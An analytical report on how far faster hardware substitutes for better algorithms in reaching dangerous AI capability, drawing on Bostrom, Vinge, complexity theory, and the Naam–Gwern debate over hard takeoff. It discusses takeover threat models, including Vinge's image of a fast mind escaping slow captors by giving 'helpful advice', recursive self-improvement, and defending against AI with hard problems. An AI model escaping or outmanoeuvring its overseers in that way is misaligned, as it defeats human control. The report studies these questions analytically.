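# How far raw speed substitutes for algorithmic insight in reaching dangerous AI capability

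## What it means to trade speed for insight

A computer can get better at a task in two ways. Its owner can run the same program on faster or more plentiful hardware, or a programmer can find a better program. Each can partly make up for a lack of the other. A chess program on a faster machine considers more moves, while one with better judgement needs to consider fewer. In artificial intelligence (AI), how well speed substitutes for insight matters for safety. If it substitutes well, an AI system with no better algorithms than its predecessors could become dangerous merely because somebody ran it faster or paid for more computation. Otherwise, the danger depends mostly on better ideas.

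In this report, an "algorithmic insight" means only a method, representation or trained judgement that reaches the same result with less computation. Examples include a mathematical shortcut for factoring numbers and what a neural network has learned about which chess moves are worth examining.

### Fast minds and better minds

The usual vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which distinguishes three ways a mind could surpass a human one. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2018) quotes his definitions. A speed superintelligence "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster". A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system". A quality superintelligence is "at least as fast as a human mind and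 vastly qualitatively smarter".

Bostrom's simplest example of a fast mind is a brain emulation, a detailed software copy of a human brain. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes a passage from his book in which an emulation running at ten thousand times human speed reads a book in a few seconds and writes a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At a million times human speed, it does a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. These figures come from multiplying human speed, so the thesis example holds only if the work is all thinking, with no waiting for experiments or a supervisor's replies.

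Hardware leaves a lot of room for such speedups. Bostrom puts the peak rate of a biological neuron at about 200 cycles a second and that of a modern microprocessor at about two billion, a ratio of ten million. Trazzi and Yampolskiy caution that clock rate alone does not determine how much a processor gets done, and that the brain does far more of its work in parallel. The ratio compares components, so it does not predict how much faster an artificial mind would think.

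The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge drew a similar distinction before Bostrom did. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, an essay for a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) called fast thinking "weak superhumanity" and reserved "strong superhumanity" for something more than a higher clock speed. To show the difference, he asked the reader to imagine a dog's mind running very fast: "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" He clearly expected the answer to be no, but allowed that it might be different if the dog's mind were "cleverly rewired" before the speed-up.

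Just before the dog example, Vinge describes a case that points the other way, in which you are locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than you do. He has little doubt that over some years of your own time, you would come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set you free. The captive and the dog both get an enormous speed-up, but only the captive benefits, because they started with different minds. A person could escape such slow-thinking captors given long enough, but on Vinge's view no amount of time would give a dog human insight. This suggests asking whether a given system would eventually finish a given task, and if so, how long it would take.

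*Superintelligence 5*, a guide written for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, summarises his distinction between direct and indirect reach. The three forms of superintelligence are good at different tasks, so their direct reach differs. But any of them could eventually build the others, so their indirect reach is the same. A fast mind of ordinary quality might spend its subjective centuries working out how to make a better mind. On that route, speed is a means of gaining insight rather than an alternative to it.

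### Three quantities that go by the name of speed

Arguments about fast AI often slide between three different quantities.

Serial speed is the rate at which a machine completes steps that each depend on the result of the previous one. Bostrom's emulation and Vinge's captive both have greater serial speed.

Parallel computation is work that separate processors do at the same time. A thousand machines can test a thousand passwords while one machine tests one. They help much less with a long proof in which every line depends on the one before, and some problems seem to be inherently serial. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed finds it in a tenth of the time, while ten ordinary people searching side by side finish only a bit sooner than one. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction between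 "depth" and "breadth" in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI. They count both among the advantages that digital minds gain as hardware improves.

Total computation per problem is the number of operations used on it, however they are arranged. Researchers can multiply it by a thousand without making any single step faster, either by letting a program run a thousand times longer or by running a thousand copies and keeping the best answer.

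Most of the available measurements vary total computation per problem, because it is easy to change a time limit or a number of attempts but impossible to order a chip with a thousand times the clock rate. The evidence therefore bears on serial speed only indirectly. Given enough memory, a processor that is k times faster can do in one hour whatever an ordinary processor does in k hours, or k ordinary processors do in one. If a thousand times more computation lets a program solve a problem, a thousandfold faster machine would let it solve the same problem in the original time. But a thousand ordinary processors may fail to match one very fast processor, so their failure on a problem doesn't show that the faster one would fail too. Experiments with generous time limits also don't measure the advantage of acting before anyone else can react, which is most of what makes Vinge's captive worrying.

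### Why a thousandfold speed-up can buy two steps

Search gives the clearest reason why ability might grow much more slowly than computation. A program that plans ahead can treat the future as a tree, with the present position at the root and one branch for each option. Each branch then splits into the options available next, and so on. The branching factor, b, is the average number of options at each step. Looking one step ahead means examining b positions, two steps b × b, and d steps about b to the power d.

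Now make the machine k times faster and give it the same time to think. It can examine k times as many positions, and the number of extra steps it can see, x, is the number for which b to the power x equals k. In other words:

x = log k / log b

Course slides from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, put the branching factor at about 35 for chess and about 6.4 for checkers. The usual figure for Go is about 250. With these values, the formula gives the following results.

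| Branching factor | Extra steps from 10× speed | From 1,000× | From 1,000,000× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.3 | 3.9 | 7.7 |
| 35 | 0.6 | 1.9 | 3.9 |
| 250 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 2.5 |

A step here is one player's turn. A thousandfold speed-up lets a chess program that examines every line of play look about two steps further ahead, one more turn for each side. With a branching factor of 6, the same speed-up adds about four steps.

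The figure of six is realistic, because a well-known algorithmic insight, alpha-beta search, cuts the branching factor of chess from 35 to about 6. Once the program has found one reply that refutes a move, it can drop the move without looking at the other replies. The lecture notes for UC Irvine's *ICS 180A, Spring 1997* (1997) work through the saving level by level. At every other level of the tree, nearly all the branches are skipped, so the effective branching factor drops to its square root, and the square root of 35 is 5.9. (This is close to the best case, in which the program looks at the strongest moves first.) The program can then search twice as deep on the same machine, eight steps ahead instead of four. Getting the extra four steps from hardware alone would take a machine 35 to the power 4, or about 1.5 million, times faster.

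The formula gives the number of steps a program can look ahead, but the value of a step depends on the problem. Two extra steps can decide a chess game but may be worth nothing in a maze with no landmarks. The formula also describes a program that examines every branch of the search tree, whereas stronger programs skip most of them.

### Measuring what the extra steps are worth

For games, the standard measure of strength is the Elo rating. Only differences between ratings mean anything, and a difference predicts a score. FIDE, the international chess federation, gave a close approximation in an older edition of its handbook. If one player is rated D points above another, the stronger player's expected score per game is

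E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. Take a lead of 200 points. Ten to the power −0.5 is about 0.32, so E is 1/1.32, or 0.76, and over a hundred games the stronger player should collect about 76 points. A lead of 400 points gives 0.91. The scale gets unreliable at the extremes, since a player who wins every game could be any distance ahead. For such perfect scores FIDE (2023) enters a notional difference of 800 points.

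Suppose every extra step of search adds roughly the same number of Elo points. The number of steps grows with the logarithm of computation, so each doubling of computation would also add roughly the same number of points. This pattern is called log-linear scaling, and it also appears well outside games. The returns to speed look steady when measured per doubling, but they shrink very quickly per unit of computation, because the tenth doubling takes as much computation as everything before it combined and adds no more points than the first.

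The returns look better when measured per year, because computation has been growing exponentially. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year the computation a dollar buys grows about 1.5 times, spending on hardware grows about 2.5 times, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of about 3. The product, rounded down, is tenfold yearly growth in what they call effective compute. At that rate, capability would rise by a steady amount each year if it followed a log-linear curve, and exponentially if it were proportional to effective compute. They regard both cases, and anything in between, as possible.

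The factor of 3 in that product represents algorithmic insight as if it were extra hardware. This is an established practice. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) estimated that the effective compute behind the largest AI experiments grew 7.5 million times between 2012 and 2018, counting both better algorithms and more hardware. Effective compute is useful for forecasting, but it hides the distinction between hardware and insight that matters here.

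### A common unit

To compare speed with insight, one needs to express the value of a better method as an amount of computation. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) do this with the compute-equivalent gain. They measure the performance of a model trained with an amount of computation C, add an improvement, such as access to a calculator or a prompt to reason step by step, and measure again. Then they estimate C′, the training compute an unimproved model would need to reach the better score. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C, so it is 5 if the improved model does as well as an ordinary model trained with five times the computation.

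In a survey by Davidson and colleagues, most improvements raised benchmark performance as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would, and many as much as a more than twentyfold increase. Prompting a model to reason step by step was worth more than a ninefold increase on many benchmarks, but each answer took about ten times as much computation to produce. Computation used to answer questions can therefore substitute for computation used in training. Davidson and colleagues took their figures from other papers and ran no experiments themselves, and they have little confidence in any single estimate. They also note that an improvement worth five times the training compute on one benchmark may not be as useful overall, since many of the improvements help only in one domain.

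The same ratio works for any measure of computation, including positions searched in chess or operations used to factor a number. Its size depends on how steeply performance rises with computation. If a chess program gains 50 Elo points with every doubling of speed, a new method worth 100 points is equivalent to two doublings, so the compute-equivalent gain is 4. If the program gained only 10 points per doubling, matching the new method would take ten doublings, and the gain would be about 1,000. Where extra speed no longer improves performance, no amount of it can match the new method, and the ratio is undefined.

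*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) showed by experiment that the advantage of a better algorithm can grow with the amount of computation used. The study trained small language models of two designs, the LSTM, an older network that takes in text one word at a time, and the Transformer, which replaced it. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the Transformer to reach an undemanding level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a stricter one. Extrapolating to the larger training runs of 2017 gave a factor of about 77. Most of the smaller refinements tested showed no such growth.

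Alpha-beta search, like the Transformer, gives a larger advantage at larger scales. In chess, it cuts the work by a factor of about 1,200 at a depth of four steps and by a factor of 1.5 million at eight. So any figure for how much speed an insight replaces applies only to a particular scale and a particular older method. Gundlach and colleagues found that the same progress can look exponential against one baseline and disappear against another.

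### What counts as dangerous

Writers on AI safety use "dangerous capability" to mean an ability that could do serious harm on a large scale if someone misused it or if the system itself acted badly. Strength at chess does not meet this definition. Three examples matter most for comparing speed with insight.

Cyber attackers find flaws in software and use them to break into systems. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI run that found and confirmed nearly a thousand Linux flaws of the kind that lets an ordinary user take control of a machine. The run also drafted repairs, but attackers need to find and confirm flaws too. Genewein and colleagues expect cheaper AI to lead both attackers and defenders to use much more of it, so in this field speed matters relative to the other side.

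Breaking encryption means recovering secrets without the key. Much everyday encryption is safe only because the known ways of breaking it would take too long, so it is a very clear case for comparing raw speed with better methods.

Automating AI research is a less direct danger. This research produces better algorithms and chips, so a system that does it well could raise both its own speed and quality. Some of the most alarming forecasts are based on this kind of self-reinforcing speed-up.

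An ability that requires an absurd amount of computation may still become affordable soon. If the cost of running a fixed AI workload falls by a factor of four every year, as Genewein and colleagues conservatively assume, a job that costs a billion dollars today would cost about $250,000 in six years.

### Two opposed theses

One view, which this report calls the speed thesis, is that enough speed makes up for a lack of insight. On this view, a system with roughly today's methods, or with a mind no better than a human one, could become a dangerous superintelligence by running fast enough. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a version of this argument. It says that physics allows minds that think tens of thousands of times faster than people, and perhaps millions or billions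 of times faster. It adds that strong superiority on only one or two dimensions may be enough for a decisive advantage, since small leads in technology and planning have often been decisive between groups of humans.

Genewein and colleagues set their bar for superintelligence at beating tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem. Ten thousand experts working for ten years put in 100,000 person-years. A single human-level mind running at a million times human speed would do that many years of thinking in about five weeks.

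According to the insight thesis, those 100,000 years would mostly be wasted, because returns to raw speed shrink so fast, or stop so early, that reaching a new level of ability depends almost entirely on better methods and better-trained judgement. Vinge's dog is the extreme case. Bostrom leaned somewhat towards this view before he wrote his book *Superintelligence*. In a short essay with the same title, Bostrom (2009) noted that an artificial neuron could run a million times faster than a biological one, but suggested that better architectures and learning algorithms, though harder to predict, "may be even more important" than processing power and memory.

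The speed thesis and the insight thesis lead to different predictions that can be measured. If the speed thesis is right, a fixed method should keep improving with more computation until it can perform dangerous tasks at an affordable price. If the insight thesis is right, performance should level off before that point, and the record should show new methods achieving what no affordable amount of hardware could have. Indirect reach, in which a program uses brute computation to discover a better method that then does the work, makes the theses harder to judge because each can partly explain the result.

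## Complexity theory: which problems a faster machine can open up

A machine a thousand times faster can sort a list several hundred times longer in the same time, but it lets a chess program search only about two steps further ahead. Computational complexity theory is the branch of computer science that studies such differences, which depend on how the work of solving a problem grows with the problem's size. Its results apply to every possible algorithm, including those nobody has invented yet, so several writers have used it to argue that no AI, however fast or clever, could pull far ahead of people.

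### How far a millionfold speed-up reaches

Let n be the size of a problem, such as the number of names to sort or cities to visit. If the work needed to solve it is proportional to n, the growth is linear. If the work is proportional to n² (quadratic), doubling n quadruples it, and if the work is proportional to n³ (cubic), doubling n multiplies it by eight. If the work is 2ⁿ steps, one form of exponential growth, adding a single item doubles it.

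Suppose a computer can solve problems up to size 100 in the time available. If running time grows as n^p, where n is the problem size, a computer k times faster can solve problems up to size 100 × k^(1/p). If running time grows as 2ⁿ, the new limit is 100 + log k / log 2, which is the earlier search formula with a branching factor of 2.

| Cost grows as | Old limit | 10× speed | 1,000× speed | 1,000,000× speed |
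|---|---|---|---|---|
| n | 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 100 million |
| n² | 100 | 316 | 3,162 | 100,000 |
| n³ | 100 | 215 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 2ⁿ | 100 | 103 | 110 | 120 |

The speed-up multiplies the limit in the first three rows but only adds to it in the last. The amount added doesn't depend on the machine's original limit, so a machine that could handle 40 items would now handle 60.

A better algorithm can do much more than a faster machine. In the problem known as 3SAT, the task is to decide whether any assignment of true and false to a set of variables meets every condition on a list. Each condition mentions up to three variables, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". Trying every assignment of n variables takes about 2ⁿ steps. *P ?= NP* (Aaronson, 2017), a survey of the field, describes a randomised algorithm from 1999 that takes about (4/3)ⁿ. Leaving smaller factors aside,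 a computer that could handle 100 variables by trying every assignment could handle about 241 with the 1999 algorithm. Reaching 241 with the old method would require a computer 2¹⁴¹ times faster, a number with 43 digits. The 1999 algorithm still takes exponential time, though, so running it on a machine a million times faster adds only about 48 variables.

### Problems with answers that are easy to check

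Computer scientists mainly distinguish running times that grow no faster than some fixed power of n, which they call polynomial, from those that outgrow every fixed power. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. This distinction is a rough guide to which algorithms are fast in practice. Aaronson concedes that an algorithm taking 1.0000001ⁿ steps would beat one taking n¹⁰⁰⁰ steps at any realistic input size. But such cases are rare, and most of the problems in P that people care about have algorithms that run in linear, quadratic or cubic time.

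NP is the class of problems in which every "yes" answer has a proof that a checking procedure, called a verifier, can confirm in polynomial time. A large jigsaw puzzle might have 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible arrangements, yet anyone can see whether a finished one fits together. Every problem in P is also in NP. The P versus NP question is whether the reverse is true, meaning that every problem whose answers are easy to check is also easy to solve.

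A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for everything in NP. It is NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. 3SAT is one example, and so is the yes-or-no form of the travelling-salesman problem, which asks whether some round trip through a list of cities is shorter than a given length. Aaronson describes the NP-complete problems as re-encodings of one another, so a single insight could give fast methods for all of them. If those methods were also efficient in practice, they would break nearly all the encryption used on the internet and let a computer find a proof of any mathematical statement that has a reasonably short one.

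Most experts think no such method exists. When the computer scientist William Gasarch polled his colleagues in 2002, 61 said that P and NP differ and 9 said that they are equal. Ten years later the count was 126 to 9. Aaronson thinks the strongest evidence is that researchers have placed thousands of problems in P and shown thousands of others to be NP-complete, but have never found one that is both.

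Whether P equals NP was still an open question in late November 2026, according to The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026). The algebraic version was settled that week, when OpenAI and Anthropic published competing proofs that the classes VP and VNP are different, as Ya Libnan's *AI’s assault on the impossible* (2026) recounts. These classes concern how much computation it takes to evaluate algebraic formulas.

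### What the time hierarchy theorem proves

Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in the 1960s that extra time makes more problems solvable. They supposed that a fast program, A, could predict whether any given program will stop within 2ⁿ steps, without running it for that long. A programmer could then write a program, B, that runs A on B's own code and does the opposite of what A predicts. If A predicts that B will stop in time, B runs forever. If A predicts that it won't, B stops at once. A is wrong in both cases, so no such program can exist. A slower program can get the right answer by running the given program for 2ⁿ steps and checking whether it stops. The task can therefore be solved in exponential time but not in polynomial time.

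The same reasoning works on a finer scale. Some problems are solvable in about n² steps but not in about n, and others in n¹⁰⁰ but not in n⁹⁹. For these problems, no algorithmic insight, by a human or a machine, can reduce the number of steps below a certain floor, and going beyond that requires more computation. This limits the insight thesis, but the proof uses artificial problems about the behaviour of programs, and the theorem does not show which practical problems have a high floor. Everything in P is in NP, and everything in NP is solvable in exponential time. Since P is smaller than the exponential class, either P is smaller than NP, or NP is smaller than the exponential class, or both, but nobody has proved which.

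Even a proof that P and NP differ would not justify using the bottom row of the table for NP-complete problems, because their running time might grow faster than every polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. The claim that 3SAT needs exponential time is a separate conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and Aaronson reports no consensus that it is true.

The contrary-program argument is also limited, because it relies only on running programs, without examining how they work. In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay proved that no argument of this sort can settle P versus NP. Settling it therefore requires a different kind of argument, and a mathematician or machine that knew only this kind would never find the answer at any speed.

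In November 2026 a design-tool company set AI agents to work on the question in public. Maier (2026), in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*, reports that after about twenty hours, 117 agents had produced 457 small results that a proof checker accepted, but that none of this suggested an answer was closer. Twenty hours is too short to tell whether a larger effort would succeed.

### Naam's argument against a rapid takeoff

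In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, the science-fiction writer Ramez Naam uses growth rates to argue against a "hard takeoff", in which AIs design successively better AIs and, within a very short time, produce one far beyond human understanding. He starts with chemistry. A dollar buys trillions of times more computing power than it did in the 1950s, but simulating molecules is still hard. Exact calculations are infeasible for more than a few electrons, and even the fastest and crudest approximations take time that grows as N², where N is the size of the system. By the table's arithmetic, a trillionfold speed-up lets a quadratic method handle a system a million times larger. If the time grew as 2ᴺ, the same speed-up would add only 40 particles.

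Naam then supposes, by analogy, that designing a mind of intelligence N also costs N². His calculation goes like this:

1. A team with a capability of 1 builds an AI with a capability of 2.
2. That AI does twice as much design work as the team did in the same time.
3. Because cost grows as the square, twice the work reaches a level √2, or about 1.41, times higher than the team reached. The second AI has a capability of 2.83, about 40% more than the first.
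4. The second AI does 1.41 times as much work as the first, so its successor is √1.41, or 1.19, times as capable as itself. The third AI reaches 3.36.

Each gain is the square root of the one before, and together they multiply to 2. The series never gets past a capability of 4, twice that of the first AI.

An earlier version of the essay said that the first AI could design only a successor "70% as intelligent as itself", a figure that still circulates. It comes from dividing by √2 where the model requires multiplying. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern quotes the figure and objects that an AI could always copy itself to get a successor 100% as intelligent. The objection is valid against the old figure but does not apply to the corrected one.

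Naam's result depends heavily on three assumptions. One is the exponent, which he borrows from chemistry. If cost grew as N to the power 1.5, the series would stop at four times the capability of the first AI, and at an exponent of 1.1 it would stop at about a thousand times. Naam accepts that a takeoff could happen if cost grew almost linearly. But nobody has measured the exponent, and there isn't even an agreed unit of intelligence to use in measuring it. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, similarly argues that forecasts of a singularity rest on growth assumptions with too little support.

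The calculation also assumes that each AI designs its successor from scratch. If each AI instead started from its own design and only had to work out the difference, the capabilities would run 2, 3.5, 5.1, 6.8 and so on. They would rise by a little under 2 each time with no ceiling, so growth would neither explode nor stop.

The other assumption is that resources stay fixed. If each generation instead gets twice as much hardware as the last, and still starts from scratch, the series becomes 2, 4, 8, 16, doubling every time even though the work required grows quadratically. Naam's own example from industry is closer to this case. He points out that Intel has used tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores to design better processors, which then helped design the next ones. Performance doubled at a roughly constant pace, with no sudden takeoff. This is useful evidence,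 although Intel's chips never replaced the engineers, as an intelligence explosion would require.

Naam also makes a simpler objection, which doesn't depend on an exponent. He argues that tens or hundreds of thousands of people will have worked on the hardware and software behind the first AI smarter than a person, and that this AI will not come close to equalling all of them together. If so, the first line of his calculation is too generous. In a friendly rebuttal, *the singularity is still closer than it appears*, Hertling (2014) compares the whole question to the Drake equation for the number of alien civilisations, because both depend on a chain of probabilities that nobody knows precisely enough to give a definite answer.

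### Gwern's reply, premise by premise

Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, takes Naam's argument as one case of a more general one and writes out the steps it needs:

1. Most of the tasks an intelligent agent has to solve are NP-hard or similarly difficult.
2. Such tasks are solvable only at small sizes.
3. So the best agent can solve only slightly larger cases than the others.
4. Solving slightly larger cases brings only slightly greater rewards.
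5. Slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run.

These five premises would imply that any one AI matters little. If we also assume that many small effects add up to a small total, they would imply that all AIs together matter little. Gwern thinks each of the five is doubtful or false.

His main reply to the first two is that NP-hardness describes the worst case, and real problems are rarely the worst case. Researchers have found the exact shortest tour of as many as 85,900 cities. Software checking routinely uses SAT solvers, programs that handle 3SAT and related problems. In one planning problem that Gwern cites, a solver handled nearly 20 million variables and 70 million conditions in 14.5 seconds, not counting the time to translate the problem into that form. A search through all the assignments would never finish. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow makes the same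 point about teaching in *AI and Intro Theory* (Computational Complexity, 2025). Students used to learn that an NP-complete problem was a reason to give up, and he now treats it as a reason to try another approach.

Typical cases are not always easy, however. Aaronson discusses 3SAT problems whose conditions are random. A solution almost always exists when there are few conditions per variable and almost never when there are many, and the difficult problems cluster around 4.27 conditions per variable. A method called survey propagation solves random problems quickly even very near that point, but it fails badly when each condition mentions four variables instead of three. Both versions belong to the same complexity class, so nobody could have predicted this difference from the class alone.

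Many tasks don't need a perfect answer. For a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world, researchers had by 2007 found a route within 0.0474% of the best possible length, and closing that gap would be worth little to a delivery company. But some problems are hard even to approximate well. If each condition in a 3SAT problem mentions exactly three variables, setting every variable by a coin toss will satisfy seven-eighths of the conditions on average. In 1997 Johan Håstad proved that a polynomial-time method guaranteed to beat seven-eighths by any fixed margin, even if only on problems that have a perfect solution, would make P equal to NP. Most experts believe P does not equal NP, and if they are right, no algorithmic insight can produce such a method.

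An algorithm can also run faster if it is specialised for its input. Sorting by comparing pairs of items takes about n log n steps, but if the items are whole numbers in a known range, a program can put each one straight into its place in about n steps. For a million items, that saves a factor of about 20 at most. Changing the problem can save far more. For example, if a warehouse robot navigates poorly, its owner can put barcodes on the floor instead of improving its vision.

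Protein folding, one of Naam's examples, shows how these escapes work together. A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds into a particular shape. Predicting that shape by finding the lowest-energy arrangement is exponentially hard in some versions of the problem, and decades of faster computers had not solved it when Naam wrote. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 then learned to predict most shapes accurately from known structures and comparisons between related proteins, without simulating the physics of folding. Its predictions are approximate and carry no guarantee. They also cover natural proteins, which fold quickly in living cells and so are hardly worst cases. Naam was right that raw speed had not been enough, but a better method overcame the difficulty he wrongly treated as a lasting barrier.

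The same is true of most of Gwern's replies to the first two premises. Approximation, specialisation and changing the problem all replace the task with an easier one that is good enough. They are strong objections to the idea that complexity keeps AI harmless, but they give little support to the speed thesis, because finding each one takes insight.

Gwern does appeal to speed in arguing against the third premise. Complexity classes leave out constant factors, meaning any fixed multiple of the running time, and specialised hardware or careful programming can make an algorithm hundreds or thousands of times faster. An algorithm with a better growth rate can even be useless in practice. The Coppersmith–Winograd method for multiplying matrices, for example, is faster only for matrices too large for any existing computer. Gwern adds that a powerful agent can acquire thousands or millions of times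 more hardware, which would let it handle much larger problems. The table suggests that he is right about polynomial running times and mostly wrong about exponential ones. A thousandfold speed-up makes the largest feasible problem about 32 times bigger if the running time is quadratic, but only 10 items bigger if it is 2ⁿ.

Gwern's argument against the last two premises, which doesn't depend on growth rates, is that a small advantage can decide a contest. His example is a chess program rated 476 Elo points above the best human, which gives it an expected score of 0.94 per game. If that were its chance of winning each game, with no draws, it would win a five-game match about 99.8% of the time. A firm that earns one percentage point more than its rivals every year pulls further ahead each year.

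Gwern also cites animal brains as a case where diminishing returns did not prevent enormous effects. A human brain has 86 billion neurons, about 113 times as many as a cat's, and humans have remade the planet. But elephants have about three times as many neurons as people. A brain's organisation clearly matters as well as its size, so we can't infer from this comparison how much of the human advantage came from extra computation.

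### Better heuristics than ours

Aaronson gives the simplest reply to the argument from hardness. If P and NP differ, the limit applies to human brains as much as to computers. To defeat humanity, robots would need only "imperfect heuristics better than the imperfect heuristics that we picked up" from evolution, not fast, exact solutions to every problem in NP. A heuristic is a rule of thumb that usually works. Complexity theory does not establish how much better than ours such rules could be.

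Keith Adams, who helped to start Facebook's AI research lab, defends the hardness view in Pebblebed's *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*. He argues that hardness has a technical definition, which "intelligence" lacks, and that hard problems limit every possible solver, however intelligent. He concludes that people could use hard problems as barriers against AI, as cryptographers do against eavesdroppers, and that any would-be superintelligence already faces many more such barriers in nature. Adams does not claim to have worked out how the barriers people build would operate.

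His argument is strong where a task requires an exhaustive search. If an attacker has to try every possible key to a cipher, the defender can offset a millionfold speed-up by adding only about 20 binary digits to the key, which is easy to do. But nobody has proved that the ciphers in everyday use require anything like an exhaustive search, and such a proof would also show that P and NP differ. Proving that a cipher is NP-hard to break wouldn't be enough either, because it would show only that some messages are hard to decode. Aaronson remarks that it would be laughable to advertise a cipher on those grounds, when users need nearly all messages to be hard to decode. Attackers also often avoid the mathematical problem altogether. Gwern lists methods that leaked documents revealed at the US National Security Agency, including intercepting computers in the post to add hidden hardware, tapping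 cables between data centres, and obtaining keys by legal order or theft.

The disagreement persists partly because both sides can point to everyday experience. Aaronson (2019), in *NP-complete Problems and Physics*, recalls that for every practical person who finds it obvious that P and NP differ "in real life", he meets another who finds it equally obvious that they are the same, because SAT solvers work so well. He thinks the second group has a biased sample, since people don't attempt searches they know to be hopeless. His example in the 2017 survey was to look for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, by checking every possible formal proof up to a billion lines long. That search is still hopeless, and finding proofs is still hard in general, but Ya Libnan reports that in November 2026 an Anthropic mathematician unveiled a proof of this particular hypothesis,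 made with help from the company's Claude model.

### Could a person with enough paper do the same?

Some people argue from computability theory, which studies what a machine could compute with unlimited time and memory, that an AI could be faster than a human but not qualitatively smarter. Under those conditions, all ordinary computers can compute the same things. A person with a pencil and endless paper can follow any program by hand, and so can compute anything an AI can. A sufficiently fast human mind would then seem able to match any superintelligence.

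The first part is true. Suppose an AI does a trillion arithmetic operations for each word it writes, a plausible figure for a large language model. A person doing one operation a second without a break would take nearly 32,000 years per word. Bostrom's mind running at a million times human speed would need eleven and a half days for each word. It could in principle produce the same text, but too slowly for anyone to hold a conversation with it.

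*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) uses a giant lookup table to show the gap between what is computable and what is feasible. The table contains a suitable reply to every possible conversation up to some length, so a machine could pass for a person by looking up its replies. Such a table is computable, but for conversations of 1,000 characters in a 30-symbol alphabet it would need about 10¹⁴⁷⁷ entries, far too many to ever build in an observable universe with around 10⁸⁰ atoms.

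Gwern illustrates the objection with an ant that has galaxies of notebooks and billions of years. The ant might in some sense work out human civilisation, but the understanding would be in the notebooks, not in the ant. He also asks how the ant came to be set up to use the notebooks well. The same question arises for the person with the pencil, who can match the AI only because somebody has supplied its program, and who would otherwise have to find that program.

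Blind search for a program takes exponentially longer as the program gets longer, because there are 2ᴸ possible programs of L binary digits. A millionfold speed-up therefore lets a searcher try programs only about 20 digits longer, or two and a half characters of typed code. Aaronson describes an algorithm that searches this way, Leonid Levin's universal search, which runs all possible programs side by side until one of them produces a valid answer. If P equals NP, it already solves every NP problem in polynomial time, but nobody uses it because running all the wrong programs imposes a fixed but enormous overhead. A fast mind could still design a better algorithm, as Bostrom expects, but it would have to know enough at the start to rule out nearly all the wrong designs without trying them.

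## Problems that must be solved one step at a time

The growth rates in the last section describe the total number of steps in a calculation, not their order. The order matters when many slow processors replace one fast one. Adding up a million numbers takes about a million additions, but half a million processors can add them in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on, finishing in 20 rounds. Other tasks can't be split up this way. An example is squaring a number, dividing by some large fixed number, keeping the remainder, and repeating this with the remainder for a million rounds. Extra processors can speed up the multiplication within a round a little, but they can't start a round until the previous one has produced its remainder.

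### Wide problems and deep problems

Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025), in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, illustrate the difference with Sudoku. In an easy puzzle, a solver can fill in many of the blanks straight from the printed numbers, so several people could work on different blanks at once. In a hard puzzle the blanks depend on one another, and the solver has to follow a long chain of deductions. A stack of easy puzzles may take as much work in total as one hard puzzle, but only the stack goes much faster with more people. (The comparison is loose, since an ordinary Sudoku has a fixed size and complexity theory is about how work grows.)

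The formal definition uses circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. A circuit's width is roughly the number of gates that work at the same time, and its depth is the longest chain of gates between input and output. A problem is parallel, and belongs to a class called TC, if circuits can solve it with a width that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size N and a depth that grows no faster than a fixed power of log N. With a million items, log N is about 20, so the depth might be 20 or 400, where a step-by-step method might need a million. An inherently serial problem can be solved in polynomial time, which puts it in the class P, but lies outside TC. Nobody has proved that such problems exist, but most complexity theorists believe they do, and Liu and colleagues assume it.

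One candidate is predicting the colour of a cell in Rule 110 after N steps. Rule 110 is a cellular automaton, a row of black and white cells that changes in steps according to a fixed rule. At each step, a white cell turns black if its right-hand neighbour is black, and a black cell turns white if both its neighbours are black. With the right starting row, Rule 110 can carry out any calculation that a computer can. A fast parallel method for predicting it would give a fast parallel method for every problem in P. Computer scientists call problems with this property P-complete.

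Predicting a cell's colour 1,000 steps ahead takes about a million cell updates. All the cells in a row can be updated at once, so 2,000 processors could finish in 1,000 rounds. A million more processors would add very little, because the only known general way to use them is to store tables of outcomes and skip ahead. A cell's colour ten steps from now depends on 21 cells, so a table for jumping ten steps at a time needs 2²¹ entries, or about two million. A table for jumping 20 steps at a time needs about two trillion. Extra processors can therefore replace some of the sequential steps, but the table grows exponentially with the length of the jump.

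### Which real problems are serial

The Serial Scaling Hypothesis is that progress on many important problems in machine learning requires more serial computation, not just more parallel computation. Liu and colleagues name four inherently serial problems: cellular automata, the mechanics of many interacting bodies, sequential decisions, and mathematical questions.

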